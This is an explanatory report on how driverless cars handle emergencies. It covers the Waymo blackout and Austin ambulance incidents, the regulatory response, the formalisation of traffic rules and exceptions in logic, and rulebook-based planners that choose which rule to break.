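On 20 December, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote assistance a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, then waited for a reply.

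Waymo (2026) described what went wrong in a filing with California's public utilities regulator. The lights began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for some hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose well above normal and replies slowed, so some cars waited at dark junctions. The company suspended its rides at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to move it.

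SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo also pointed out that some stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion.

According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), one disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledged that the city's records were a poor guide to the total effect, because staff were too busy with the emergency to keep track of robotaxis.

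The blackout also shows a limit of the rule of three. Seven thousand crossings are 23 times as many as the 300 needed to confirm a failure rate below 1 per cent. But they all took place during one power cut, so they were not independent. There were too few staff to answer the cars' requests, and testing a single car at a single junction would not have revealed that. Suppose every car works as its designers intended, but staff can answer only 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one in the queue waits 15 minutes.

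Koopman called this an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The distinction helps in deciding what to repair, but it doesn't show that the specification was adequate. If a car depends on a human reply, its designers also have to specify what it does when no reply comes.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested several ways this could happen. The power cut might have knocked out the mobile network, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's later account points to the queue. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

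Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These sensible changes add blackouts to the list of known situations after one has happened. They may not help in a disaster that also takes down the mobile network. In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025), Koopman said that an earthquake would have been a problem. He and the engineer Missy Cummings want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

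### The blocked ambulance in Austin

The failure in Austin involved one car. Shortly before 2 am on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire near a beer garden on West Sixth Street, killing three people and injuring 15. An ambulance service commander told a city meeting that a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after the first emergency call and blocked an ambulance, The Austin Chronicle reported. The ambulance had to take another route.

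Waymo said the car was on its way to collect a rider when it came to a blocked road and began a U-turn, according to Fox News' *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting*. The company said the ambulance appeared during the turn and the car yielded. The car stood across the road for more than a minute until a police officer got in and moved it, according to ABC13's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*.

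If that account is right, the car made two reasonable decisions that worked badly together. Turning round was a good response to a blocked road, and stopping is usually a good response to an ambulance. But the instruction to stop suits a car at the side of the road, and this one was across it. The car could have passed a catalogue of tests that covered U-turns and ambulances separately.

The consequences were probably small. The ambulance service said the delay had no significant effect on patient care, according to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Obstructed Ambulance Responding to Austin Mass Shooting* (2026). This was partly luck, since another route was open and an officer was close enough to help.

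### The regulator's letter

On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) called the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses, and rejected the idea that such scenes were rare "edge cases".

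That judgement affects how much a company can excuse by saying that no list of situations can be complete. Nobody could have listed every detail of the night in Austin, but any reasonable list would include ambulances, blocked roads and power cuts, which are common enough for a company to test or stage. The letter weakens the defence that nobody could have expected these situations, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, because it gave no figures for how often the cars interfered or got out of the way.

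Members of Congress then introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines, digital boundaries to keep robotaxis away from emergency scenes, and enforceable performance standards, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that regulators should also test the cars' default behavior. Manufacturers would identify situations where ordinary rules may conflict with an emergency, and demonstrate what the car does in each one and when its confidence drops.

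### A better default than stopping

Stopping can be dangerous even in ordinary driving. Reed and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Goodall found that automated cars were rear-ended 4.8 times as often as cars with human drivers. He thought a likely reason was where and when the automated cars stopped at junctions. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a minimal risk condition.

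A default could instead depend on where the car is when its software can't determine what to do. A car at the side of the road can wait there. One in a junction or across a lane could first finish its manoeuvre, or creep to the nearest place where others can get past, and then request help. The default would also need a time limit, so that a car that has had no reply after perhaps 20 seconds does something more useful than wait.

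This default would still be wrong sometimes. A car creeping forward could run over a fire hose, or a person lying where its sensors can't see. The designer has to weigh that danger against the harm of blocking the road, which is greater when an emergency vehicle behind the car needs to pass.

In Austin, the car might have cleared the street legally by finishing its U-turn. But when a car is first in line at a red light, the nearest place out of an ambulance's way may be past the stop line, so a programmer who wants the car to make room has to write an exception to the rule about stopping at red lights.

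## How are traffic rules and their exceptions written for a machine?

Before a car can cross a stop line for an ambulance, engineers have to write that exception in terms the car can check. They replace each word of the rule with something the car can measure, then join the measurements in a formula. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of this work, gives the example of a rule against crossing a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle with caution.

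### From the statute to a formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned parts of German motorway law into formulas. They gathered the statutes and the court decisions that interpret them, then restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, which lawyers can check without reading logic. They then defined the facts a car would have to measure and finally combined those facts in a formula.

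The solid-line rule might be restated as follows: the car may be over the line only while it passes a vehicle that has broken down in its lane, at no more than 20 km/h, and only if it can get back before any oncoming vehicle arrives. The table shows how a programmer could define the main terms. The 0.1 m/s threshold for standing still comes from Manas and Paschke's *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, and the other numbers are illustrative.

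| Words in the rule | Possible definition | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | Any part of the car is beyond the line on its map | Road crews have moved the line since the map was made |
| Stalled vehicle | A vehicle ahead in the lane that has moved at less than 0.1 m/s for 60 seconds | It is the last vehicle in a queue at a red light |
| With caution | At most 20 km/h, with time to get back before any oncoming vehicle arrives | Somebody steps out from behind the stalled vehicle |

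Defining "with caution" involves a trade-off between two dangers, and the phrase doesn't specify which matters more. Suppose the car has to drive 30 m in the oncoming lane. At 20 km/h this takes 5.4 seconds, in which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 75 m, so the road must be clear for at least 105 m when the manoeuvre starts. At 30 km/h it takes 3.6 seconds and needs only 80 m of clear road. Driving slowly protects a person who steps out from behind the van, but it keeps the car in the wrong lane for longer.

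The last step uses temporal logic, which adds words about time to "and", "or", "not" and "if". "Always" means that a statement is true at every moment of the drive. "Eventually" means that it is true at some later moment, and "once" that it was true at some earlier one. In metric temporal logic, the version both groups of researchers used, these words can have time limits. The rule without its exception is short:

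ALWAYS (NOT over the line)

With the exception, it becomes:

ALWAYS (IF over the line, THEN a stalled vehicle was ahead ONCE in the last 15 seconds AND speed is at most 20 km/h AND there is time to get back)

The formula needs "once" because the van is no longer ahead when the car is halfway past it. Without that word, the exception would end while the car was still in the wrong lane.

Maierhofer and colleagues use the same device in their rule on following distance. If another driver cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car has three seconds to restore it before it violates the rule. They also had to give numbers to vague words. German law generally forbids a car to drive faster than the traffic on its left, but allows slightly higher speeds when that traffic is queuing. They took "slightly" to mean less than 20 km/h.

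A programmer can store the exception as a separate layer and edit it without changing the basic rule. Manas and colleagues see a further benefit, because the car can log both that it crossed a solid line and that the conditions for the exception were met. Someone investigating the manoeuvre would then know which exception the car had relied on.

### Checking the formulas against real driving

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all filmed by drone on German motorways for several seconds each. About 99 per cent of the vehicles obeyed the rule about overtaking traffic on the left, 78 per cent kept to the speed limit and 63 per cent kept a safe distance. Only 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested.

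This shows that the formulas can run on real data, but not that they match the law, because no court had judged these drivers. The result for following distance depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions that the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes almost as hard as the vehicle in front. If both vehicles are travelling at 108 km/h, the formula requires a gap of only 11 m. With a human reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the gap would be 23 m. A German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54 m. Applying that rule to the same recordings would probably have identified far more violations.

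Three of the rules had a perfect score, but mostly because the recordings didn't test them. Nobody stopped on the carriageway, made a U-turn or got stuck in a jam that required drivers to clear a lane for emergency vehicles. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain even fewer exceptions than violations, so researchers usually have to create scenes to test them.

### The ambulance at the red light

Manas and Paschke did this for the ambulance case. Their basic rule, taken from German law, requires a car at a junction with a red light to stop before the stop line. They added the exception with an "or":

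ALWAYS (IF at a junction AND the light is red, THEN (the stop line is just ahead AND the car is stopped) OR (a priority vehicle is behind AND the car crosses the stop line))

In one test, researchers took a traffic scene in which a car crosses the line to let an emergency vehicle through, and edited a copy so that the car stayed where it was and the emergency vehicle ran into it. They also tested a rule that a car must stop at a green light if a pedestrian is on the crossing.

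The paper counts the car that stayed put as breaking the rule, but the printed formula does not, because a stationary car behind the stop line satisfies the part before "or", however long the ambulance waits. The exception only permits the car to move, whereas German law requires it to make way. To encode this duty, a programmer has to add another formula, perhaps one requiring the car to clear the way within ten seconds if a siren is behind it and the ambulance can't get past.

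The definitions also cause problems. "Just ahead" means within one metre, so a car that stops 1.5 m short of the line breaks the rule. If "behind" uses the same distance, as the paper implies, an ambulance waiting 5 m back doesn't trigger the exception. When the ambulance pulls out to overtake, it is no longer behind the car in its lane, so the exception ends while the light is still red and the car is over the line. The formula also has no test for cross traffic. The researchers left out a test for a siren or blue lights for brevity, so a car could run the red light for an ambulance that isn't responding to an emergency.

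All these faults are easy to repair, and Manas and Paschke describe their work as an initial approach. But someone has to imagine the scene in enough detail to notice each fault, and this example covers only one exception to one rule.

The check was also slow, taking about 2.7 seconds per rule. That may be tolerable for a car waiting at a red light, but a car at 50 km/h travels 37 m in that time, so the check would be useless in the swerve case. Manas and Paschke suggest checking for exceptions only when the car detects something relevant, such as a priority vehicle or a pedestrian. They also assumed that the car had detected the emergency correctly, which it might not do on a real road.

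### Letting a stronger rule defeat a weaker one

In the temporal logic above, a programmer adds an exception by rewriting the formula. Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions more as a lawyer would. "Deontic" means that it deals with what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can defeat a conclusion that would otherwise follow. The ambulance case might need three rules:

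- If the light is red, crossing the stop line is forbidden.
- If the light is red, a siren is behind the car, there is no room at the side and the junction is clear, crossing is permitted.
- If a police officer signals the car to stop, crossing is forbidden.

The programmer then ranks the police officer's signal above the siren, and the siren above the red light. If the light is red and there is no siren or officer, the car must wait. If an ambulance arrives with its siren on, the car may go through the red light, but if an officer then raises a hand, the car must wait again. To add another exception, the programmer writes one more rule and ranks it, without changing the others.

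Some rules should have no exceptions, and the logic has a separate category for them. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which uses the method to encode laws for robots, calls these strict rules because their conclusions always follow when their conditions are true. It also describes operators for belief and intention, which could help encode the defence of necessity. A programmer would still have to define when a car's sensor data amount to a reasonable belief.

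If two rules conflict and neither outranks the other, the logic draws neither conclusion. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) calls the logic sceptical for this reason. If a programmer forgot to rank the siren rule against the red-light rule, the program would produce neither a contradiction nor an answer, and the car would fall back on its default. The logic also includes defeaters, which block a conclusion without proving the opposite. For example, a dirty rear camera could block the conclusion that nothing is behind the car without showing that an ambulance is there.

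*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) mentions a version of Queensland's overtaking rules written in defeasible deontic logic and parts of the German traffic code written in temporal logic. Defeasible deontic logic suits overtaking law well because that law consists largely of prohibitions with exceptions. Temporal logic is more convenient when a rule depends on timing, such as the rule that gives a car three seconds to restore its gap.

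In these versions, both methods treat each fact as either true or false. Permission to cross for an ambulance requires the junction to be clear, so, as Goodall argued, someone still has to choose a confidence threshold before the logic can use that fact.

### Finding conflicts before the car drives

A programmer can also search for conflicts before the car meets them on the road. For example, one rule may forbid the car to cross the stop line on red, and another may require it to make way for a siren. Whether the car can obey both depends on whether the light is red, whether a siren is behind the car and whether there is room to pull aside. These three facts produce eight combinations, and the rules conflict in only one, when the light is red, a siren is behind the car and there is no room to pull aside.

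A person can't find all the conflicts among hundreds of rules by hand. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them, with clocks that track time. A program called a model checker then runs several automata together and explores every combination of states they can reach. The rules conflict if any of these combinations leaves no move that satisfies them all.

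Time limits matter because a car can resolve some conflicts between rules by waiting. Suppose the law gave a car stopped at a red light ten seconds to make way for an ambulance. The car could obey both rules if the light were going to turn green in eight seconds, but not if it were going to stay red for another 40.

Rakow and Schwammberger (2023), in *Brake or Drive*, outline a plan for this kind of search but report no results. They would start with no model of the road and add detail gradually. Early runs would report some false conflicts. For instance, a rule to stop at red lights conflicts with a rule never to stop on a motorway, until the model includes the fact that motorways don't normally have traffic lights. Adding detail removes these errors but quickly multiplies the number of states, so they would resolve each conflict as they find it and then analyse the resulting cases separately.

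Rakow and Schwammberger discuss a proposal for resolving conflicts between traffic rules, based on Britain's Highway Code, in which rules that use "must" take priority over rules that use "should". If an ambulance needs to pass a car waiting at a red light in Britain, the car would stay where it is, because stopping at the light is a "must" and letting the ambulance pass is only a "should". The proposal doesn't resolve the conflict in Germany, where both are legal duties.

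### How much of the traffic code is in code?

Researchers have probably formalised only a small share of any country's traffic code, though no published figure seems to exist. Manas and colleagues write that most research covers only a subset of the rules, such as those for motorway driving or basic traffic signals, and that encoding a single jurisdiction's full code is a daunting task. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) covers only the rules for dual carriageways.

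Maierhofer and colleagues' paper presents nine motorway rules, which draw on parts of eight of the roughly fifty sections in Germany's road traffic regulations. They published a longer list online and later extended the work to urban junctions. The motorway rules assume a road with no junctions, so they don't cover red lights.

Accuracy is even harder to state because it can mean two things. One is whether a program applies its formula correctly, which researchers can test and some have proved mathematically for rules such as following distance. The other is whether the formula means the same as the statute, which is a legal question. To measure that, researchers would have to run the program on a large set of cases that lawyers had already decided, including emergencies, and compare the answers.

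Large language models might speed up the work. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system in which one component retrieves the relevant traffic law and a language model interprets it for the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the local law, determines that the car must stop and generates an explanation. The same software could in principle work in another country if given that country's laws.

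Manas and colleagues warn that language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or give inconsistent answers. A misread exception is especially hard to notice, because a car that never crosses a solid line will appear to obey the law until it needs to pass a broken-down van. Small error rates also matter because a traffic code contains many rules. If a code has 200 rules and a model translates each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, about ten will be wrong. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is an 18 per cent chance of at least one error, if the errors are independent.

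The survey suggests a safer method, in which legal experts write the rules in restricted English and an ordinary program converts them into temporal logic, so that the same sentence always produces the same formula. A language model could still draft the restricted English, provided a lawyer checked it before any car used it. This would be slower than letting the model interpret the law on the road, but it would catch more mistakes before they could hurt anybody.

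### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

People also translate rules inconsistently, even rules that look purely numerical. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, a computer scientist at the American military academy West Point, and three colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that would enforce speed limits. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, this seemed a fair test of whether an algorithm can apply a law because speeding is a strict liability offence. The driver's reason for speeding doesn't matter, so a program apparently only has to compare two numbers.

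The programmers were third-year computer science students. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), they all received a realistic set of speed limits and speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. They had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets. One group had to follow the letter of the law and another its intent, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) also describes. A third group worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed.

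All the programs analysed the same trip, but they issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a driver who spends ten minutes over the limit could get no tickets or 600. The programmers had to decide whether to count consecutive readings as one offence or many, and whether to allow a tolerance, as police officers often do. The reviewed specification reduced the differences between programs but didn't eliminate them.

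The experiment was about issuing tickets, but a self-driving car's programmers face the same choices. To apply the British standard in section 3, for example, they have to decide what counts as a single infraction. A three-second swerve over a solid line could count as one infraction, or as 30 if the software checks the car's position ten times a second, so two companies could report very different infraction rates for identical driving. The experiment also included no emergencies, and an exception for necessity would almost certainly have made the programs differ more.

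### "Necessary", "reasonable" and "with caution"

The words that matter most in an emergency, such as "necessary" and "reasonable", are among the hardest to define, though the difficulty depends on the situation. In the swerve case, a programmer can define "necessary" fairly well. The planner compares many possible trajectories, and crossing the line is necessary if every lawful trajectory ends in a collision and one that crosses the line does not. "Necessary" is harder to define in the hospital case, because the lawful alternatives include waiting for an ambulance, and the car can't calculate when that will arrive. "Reasonable" is harder still, because defining it means deciding how much risk or delay somebody should have to accept before breaking a rule.

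Engineers usually reply that they can choose a number. Some researchers take it from court decisions, and others from driving data. Manas and colleagues describe one project that used hundreds of recorded lane changes to determine how far a car can move sideways before it interferes with others, and another that let cars exceed the speed limit by 5 per cent to match how police enforce it. Copying normal practice is sensible when the law itself refers to what drivers normally do. But 37 per cent of the drivers in the motorway recordings followed too closely even by a lenient formula, so a threshold copied from them could allow self-driving cars to tailgate. There are also few recordings of drivers making way for an ambulance at a red light, so it would be hard to take a number for that case from driving data.

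Industry standards could at least make companies' numbers consistent, as Prakken proposed. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from an engineers' professional body, lists assumptions about other road users that a safety model should include, such as how hard they may brake. It doesn't set the values, though, so two companies can follow it and still keep very different distances from other road users. A standard that did set them would be easier to enforce, but engineers would then be deciding how much risk is acceptable, which many people would prefer to leave to a legislature.

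The remaining reply is to keep a person involved. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), by Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, including the team that ran the speeding experiment, argues that automated law enforcement should preserve some human inefficiency, because people are better at judging context and because inefficiency protects against perfect enforcement. For a self-driving car, a lawyer can check the restated rule before the trip, and a supervisor can sometimes approve a manoeuvre during it. When there is no time for approval, a court can still judge the manoeuvre afterwards, but only if the car has kept its measurements. A log entry such as "oncoming lane clear" records only the software's conclusion, and the court also needs to know how far the car's sensors could see.

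## How does the car choose which rule to break?

Even when engineers have written every traffic rule as a precise formula, sometimes no trajectory obeys them all. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 11 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car brakes as hard as it can in its own lane, it hits them at about 15 km/h. If it moves 1 m over the solid centre line, it hits nobody. It could also mount the kerb, but somebody is standing on the pavement. To choose between these trajectories, the car's planner needs a way to compare one broken rule with another.

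### Constraints and costs

Engineers can give the planner a rule as a hard constraint or as a cost. D'Amato and colleagues, citing a 2017 paper by Sarah Thornton and others, list obeying traffic law and avoiding collisions as possible constraints, and a jerky ride as a typical cost. The planner discards every trajectory that breaks a constraint, however good it is in other ways. Among those left, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost:

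total cost = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Each s is a violation score that measures how far the trajectory breaks one rule, and each w is the penalty weight for breaking that rule.

If staying between the centre line and the kerb is a constraint and a collision is only penalised, the car brakes and hits the pedestrian. If avoiding a collision is also a constraint, no trajectory satisfies all the constraints. The car then has to fall back on a default, which would probably be to brake, so it would hit the pedestrian anyway.

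Engineers can avoid this problem by giving the car a penalty for crossing the line, but they have to choose its size. Suppose they set it at 20 points, and the penalty for delay at 1 point per second. The car will then cross the line to save 21 seconds behind a slow tractor, when nobody is in danger. If they raise the penalty for crossing to 10,000 points to prevent this, but have set the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 5,000, the car will hit a pedestrian rather than cross the line. Such a mistake is much harder to spot with thirty rules than with three. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe weighted sums of penalties as unintuitive to tune.

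### Rulebooks

A rulebook ranks the rules by priority instead of assigning a penalty to each. Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019, and one of them, Emilio Frazzoli, helped develop it further at the driverless car company Motional.

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order. Each rule gives every trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the trajectory obeys the rule and rises as the breach gets worse. Each rule can have its own unit. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) gives a car that strays 1 m into the next lane a score of 1 m. The score for a collision could be the energy of the impact. The rules need not be laws, so a rulebook can also include comfort or progress towards the destination.

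The priority order doesn't have to rank every rule against every other. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), Wongpiromsarn, a computer scientist at Iowa State University, gives examples of how two rules can relate. Avoiding a collision ranks above using the indicators correctly. Staying on the drivable part of the road and respecting the direction of the lane might rank equally. The safety of property and the safety of animals might be incomparable, meaning the rulebook neither ranks one above the other nor treats them as equal.

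One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a more important rule that it breaks less badly. If one trajectory kills a dog and an otherwise identical one demolishes a fence, neither is better when the two rules they break are not ranked against each other. The car still has to choose a trajectory, so engineers eventually have to add a ranking or some other way of choosing. Leaving the rules unranked at least makes it clear that nobody has yet decided which matters more.

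Rules of equal rank raise a different problem. If staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit are equally important, the planner needs a common scale for metres and km/h to compare a car half a metre over the line with one 10 km/h over the limit. Xiao and colleagues convert every score to a number between 0 and 1, partly by dividing by the largest breach they consider possible. If an engineer changes that maximum, it changes how much speeding counts as equal to a given distance over the line, and the planner may choose a different trajectory.

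### Ranking the three trajectories

A simple rulebook for the swerve case might have four rules. The table assumes for now that the person on the pavement stands still and the car passes half a metre away.

| Rule, most important first | Brake in lane | Cross the line | Mount the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone | Impact at 15 km/h | 0 | 0 |
| Pass at least 1 m from people | 1 m too close | 0 | 0.5 m too close |
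| Stay on the road | 0 | 0 | 1 m over the kerb |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 1 m over the line | 1 m over the edge |

The planner compares the scores one rule at a time, starting with the most important. Braking ranks last because it is the only option that hits someone. Crossing the line scores better than mounting the kerb on the next rule, so crossing ranks first. It would still rank first if the car had to go 3 m over the line, because the more important rules already determine the order.

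Hardly anyone would object to crossing an empty lane. If an oncoming car blocks that lane, the self-driving car has to choose between mounting the kerb and braking, and here the table's ranking is much less convincing. Mounting the kerb ranks above braking only on the assumption that the bystander won't move.

Suppose instead that there is a 2 per cent chance of hitting the bystander at 30 km/h. The energy of an impact rises with the square of speed, so if hitting the pedestrian at 15 km/h scores 1, hitting the bystander scores 4. The planner needs a risk measure to turn the range of possible scores into one number. Wongpiromsarn allows a different measure for each rule, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking.

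| Risk measure | Brake in lane | Mount the kerb | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1 | 0.08 | Mount the kerb |
| Score that 95 per cent of outcomes don't exceed | 1 | 0 | Mount the kerb |
| Average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes | 1 | 1.6 | Brake |
| Worst possible outcome | 1 | 4 | Brake |

The 95 per cent measure is the least suitable here. It leaves out any outcome with less than a one in 20 chance of happening, however serious, so it makes mounting the kerb look harmless. Choosing among the other measures is partly a moral decision. An engineer who picks the average has decided that a bystander should face a small chance of serious injury so that a pedestrian can avoid a certain but probably less serious injury.

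The 2 per cent also depends on what the car does. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car that slows down near a crossing makes a pedestrian more likely to step out. Likewise, a bystander may jump back when a car comes over the kerb, or jump the wrong way. The planner therefore has to predict people's reactions to each trajectory separately.

### When a tiny risk outranks everything else

A more general flaw of strict priority is that it lets the car break a lower-ranked rule for any gain on a higher-ranked one, however small. Imagine a car driving legally past a row of parked cars, with a 1.0 in a million chance of hitting someone. Moving half a metre over the solid line would take it further from any opening doors and cut the chance to 0.9 in a million. Avoiding collisions outranks staying in lane, so the car crosses the line. The benefit is one fewer collision in every ten million such manoeuvres,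 which is probably smaller than the error in the software's estimate.

Two trajectories almost never have exactly the same estimated collision risk, so the top rule would decide nearly every choice. The car might not even set off, because it is less likely to hit someone if it stays parked.

Wongpiromsarn's remedy is to give each rule a threshold and count only the risk above it:

excess risk = the larger of (risk − threshold) and 0

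With a threshold of 2 in a million, both trajectories past the parked cars have an excess risk of zero. They tie on the collision rule, so the lane rule decides between them and the car stays in its lane. But if the risks were 3.0 and 2.9 in a million, both above the threshold, the car would cross the line again for the same tiny difference.

Someone also has to defend the threshold. If a fleet makes 50 million such manoeuvres a year, a threshold of 2 in a million could allow up to 100 collisions. That may be far better than human driving, but a company would have to say openly that it chose the number.

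Thresholds are particularly useful in the hospital case. The car has no reason to speed for the man with chest pain unless its rulebook includes a rule about getting him to hospital, which might be scored in minutes. If that rule ranks below the speed limit, the car never speeds for him. If it ranks above, the car keeps going faster to save every second it can, until a more important rule, such as avoiding collisions, stops it. With a threshold of ten minutes, the car would cover the 10 km at 60 km/h and have no reason to go faster. If the hospital were 15 km away, the car would need to drive at 90 km/h to meet the threshold, so the collision rule would have to limit its speed.

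Engineers can also go back to using weights for some of the rules. They might keep avoiding collisions as the top priority and let the planner weigh delay against comfort below it, where a badly chosen weight does little harm. On the hospital trip, though, the planner would be weighing the passenger's health against the safety of people along the route, and nobody can set those weights without deciding how much risk strangers should bear for him.

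### Breaking as little as possible

When the car can't obey every rule, minimum-violation planning searches for the trajectory that does best under the priority order. Xiao and colleagues do this by relaxing rules step by step. In one of their examples, avoiding collisions is at the top, staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit are in the middle, and comfort is at the bottom. The planner first looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule. If there is none, it allows an uncomfortable ride, then a breach of the middle rules, then both. It allows a collision only if all of those steps fail. At each step it keeps the breaches as small as it can. The limits of the car's brakes and steering remain hard constraints.

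In one of the three simulated street scenes used to test the method, the car had to pass between a parked vehicle and a moving one. The faster it went, the more space it had to leave, so it couldn't keep clear of both without dropping below the minimum speed. The minimum speed was the least important rule, so the car broke it and slowed down, as most drivers would.

The result was less sensible when a vehicle was parked in the car's lane and a pedestrian had just got out of it. The car stopped behind the vehicle and stayed there. This was correct under the priority order, because stopping broke only the minimum speed rule, while going round would also have meant leaving the lane. Xiao and colleagues accepted that this might not be desirable, and they had to step in and relax the lane rule as well before the car would go round. It then scored only 0.058 out of 1 for leaving its lane.

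The same thing could happen in the ambulance case if the rule to stop at a red light ranks above the rule to make way. The planner would be working correctly, and the mistake would be in the order of the rules.

Xiao and colleagues also use the method to judge a drive afterwards. The drive fails if the planner can find a better trajectory for the same scene. One hand-drawn drive scored just 0.01 for passing too close to a pedestrian, and it failed because another trajectory kept clear of the pedestrian by leaving the lane. This test resembles asking whether a driver who claims necessity had a reasonable alternative, but it is much stricter, because the drive fails even if the alternative is only slightly better. The researchers acknowledged that this could fail too many drives, and suggested adding a "provisional pass" that would lead to further investigation.

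### Planning fast enough for a swerve

Relaxing rules in turn can be slow. If the car may obey or break each rule, six rules give 64 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. Veer and colleagues avoid checking them all by choosing weights that reproduce the priority order. With three rules, obeying the most important one is worth about 8.1 points, the next 4.0 and the last 2.0. The two lower rules together are worth only 6.0, so obeying both can't make up for breaking the first. In general, the rule in position i of N is worth a^(N−i+1) points, where a is slightly more than 2. A small bonus for obeying the rules by a wider margin breaks ties between trajectories.

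The planner first compares 7,776 rough trajectories, built from combinations of braking or accelerating and steering left, right or straight on. It then makes small adjustments to the best one. To calculate which adjustments help, it replaces the sudden jump in points between obeying and breaking a rule with a steep slope. This can miss the best possible trajectory, but it usually improves on the rough one.

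Three of the six simulated scenes are versions of the swerve case, with a stationary vehicle ahead. When the car was going too fast to stop and had a gap on its left, it crossed the dashed line. When another car blocked the gap, it crossed the solid line on its right and drove around on the shoulder. When it was slow enough to stop, it stopped. All three responses came from one ranked list of rules, without a separate exception for any of them. Avoiding a collision ranked highest of these rules, followed by not crossing the solid line, not crossing the dashed line, and keeping to the minimum speed.

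In these scenes, the planner computed each plan in at most 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m. That is fast enough for many swerves. But the researchers assumed the planner knew where every other vehicle would go, and left uncertainty about their movements to later work. In a real emergency, the hardest thing to predict may be whether the gap on the left will still be there in two seconds.

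Their formula also handles unavoidable crashes badly. Points depend almost entirely on whether the car obeys a rule, and much less on how badly it breaks one. Suppose every trajectory hits the vehicle ahead. A car that brakes to 1 m/s before the impact breaks both the collision rule and the minimum speed rule of 2 m/s. A car that hits at 10 m/s breaks only the collision rule, so it gets more points. Engineers who notice this problem could fix it by scoring collisions by their severity, or by dropping the minimum speed when a crash is imminent.

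### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some conflicts between rules arise only because the planner doesn't look far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. A planner that looks two seconds ahead detects no violation until the car is almost at the sign and has no room to move back into its lane. The researchers trained a program to estimate future violations and added its estimate to the planner's cost function, so that the car could move back earlier.

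Researchers ranked three German motorway rules, putting safe following distance first, the no-overtaking sign second and the rule against driving faster than traffic on the left last. They report that in tests on recorded motorway traffic, the system could predict and prevent violations beyond the planner's horizon. This would help with a sign that the car can detect 100 m away, but not with a pedestrian who steps out 11 m ahead.

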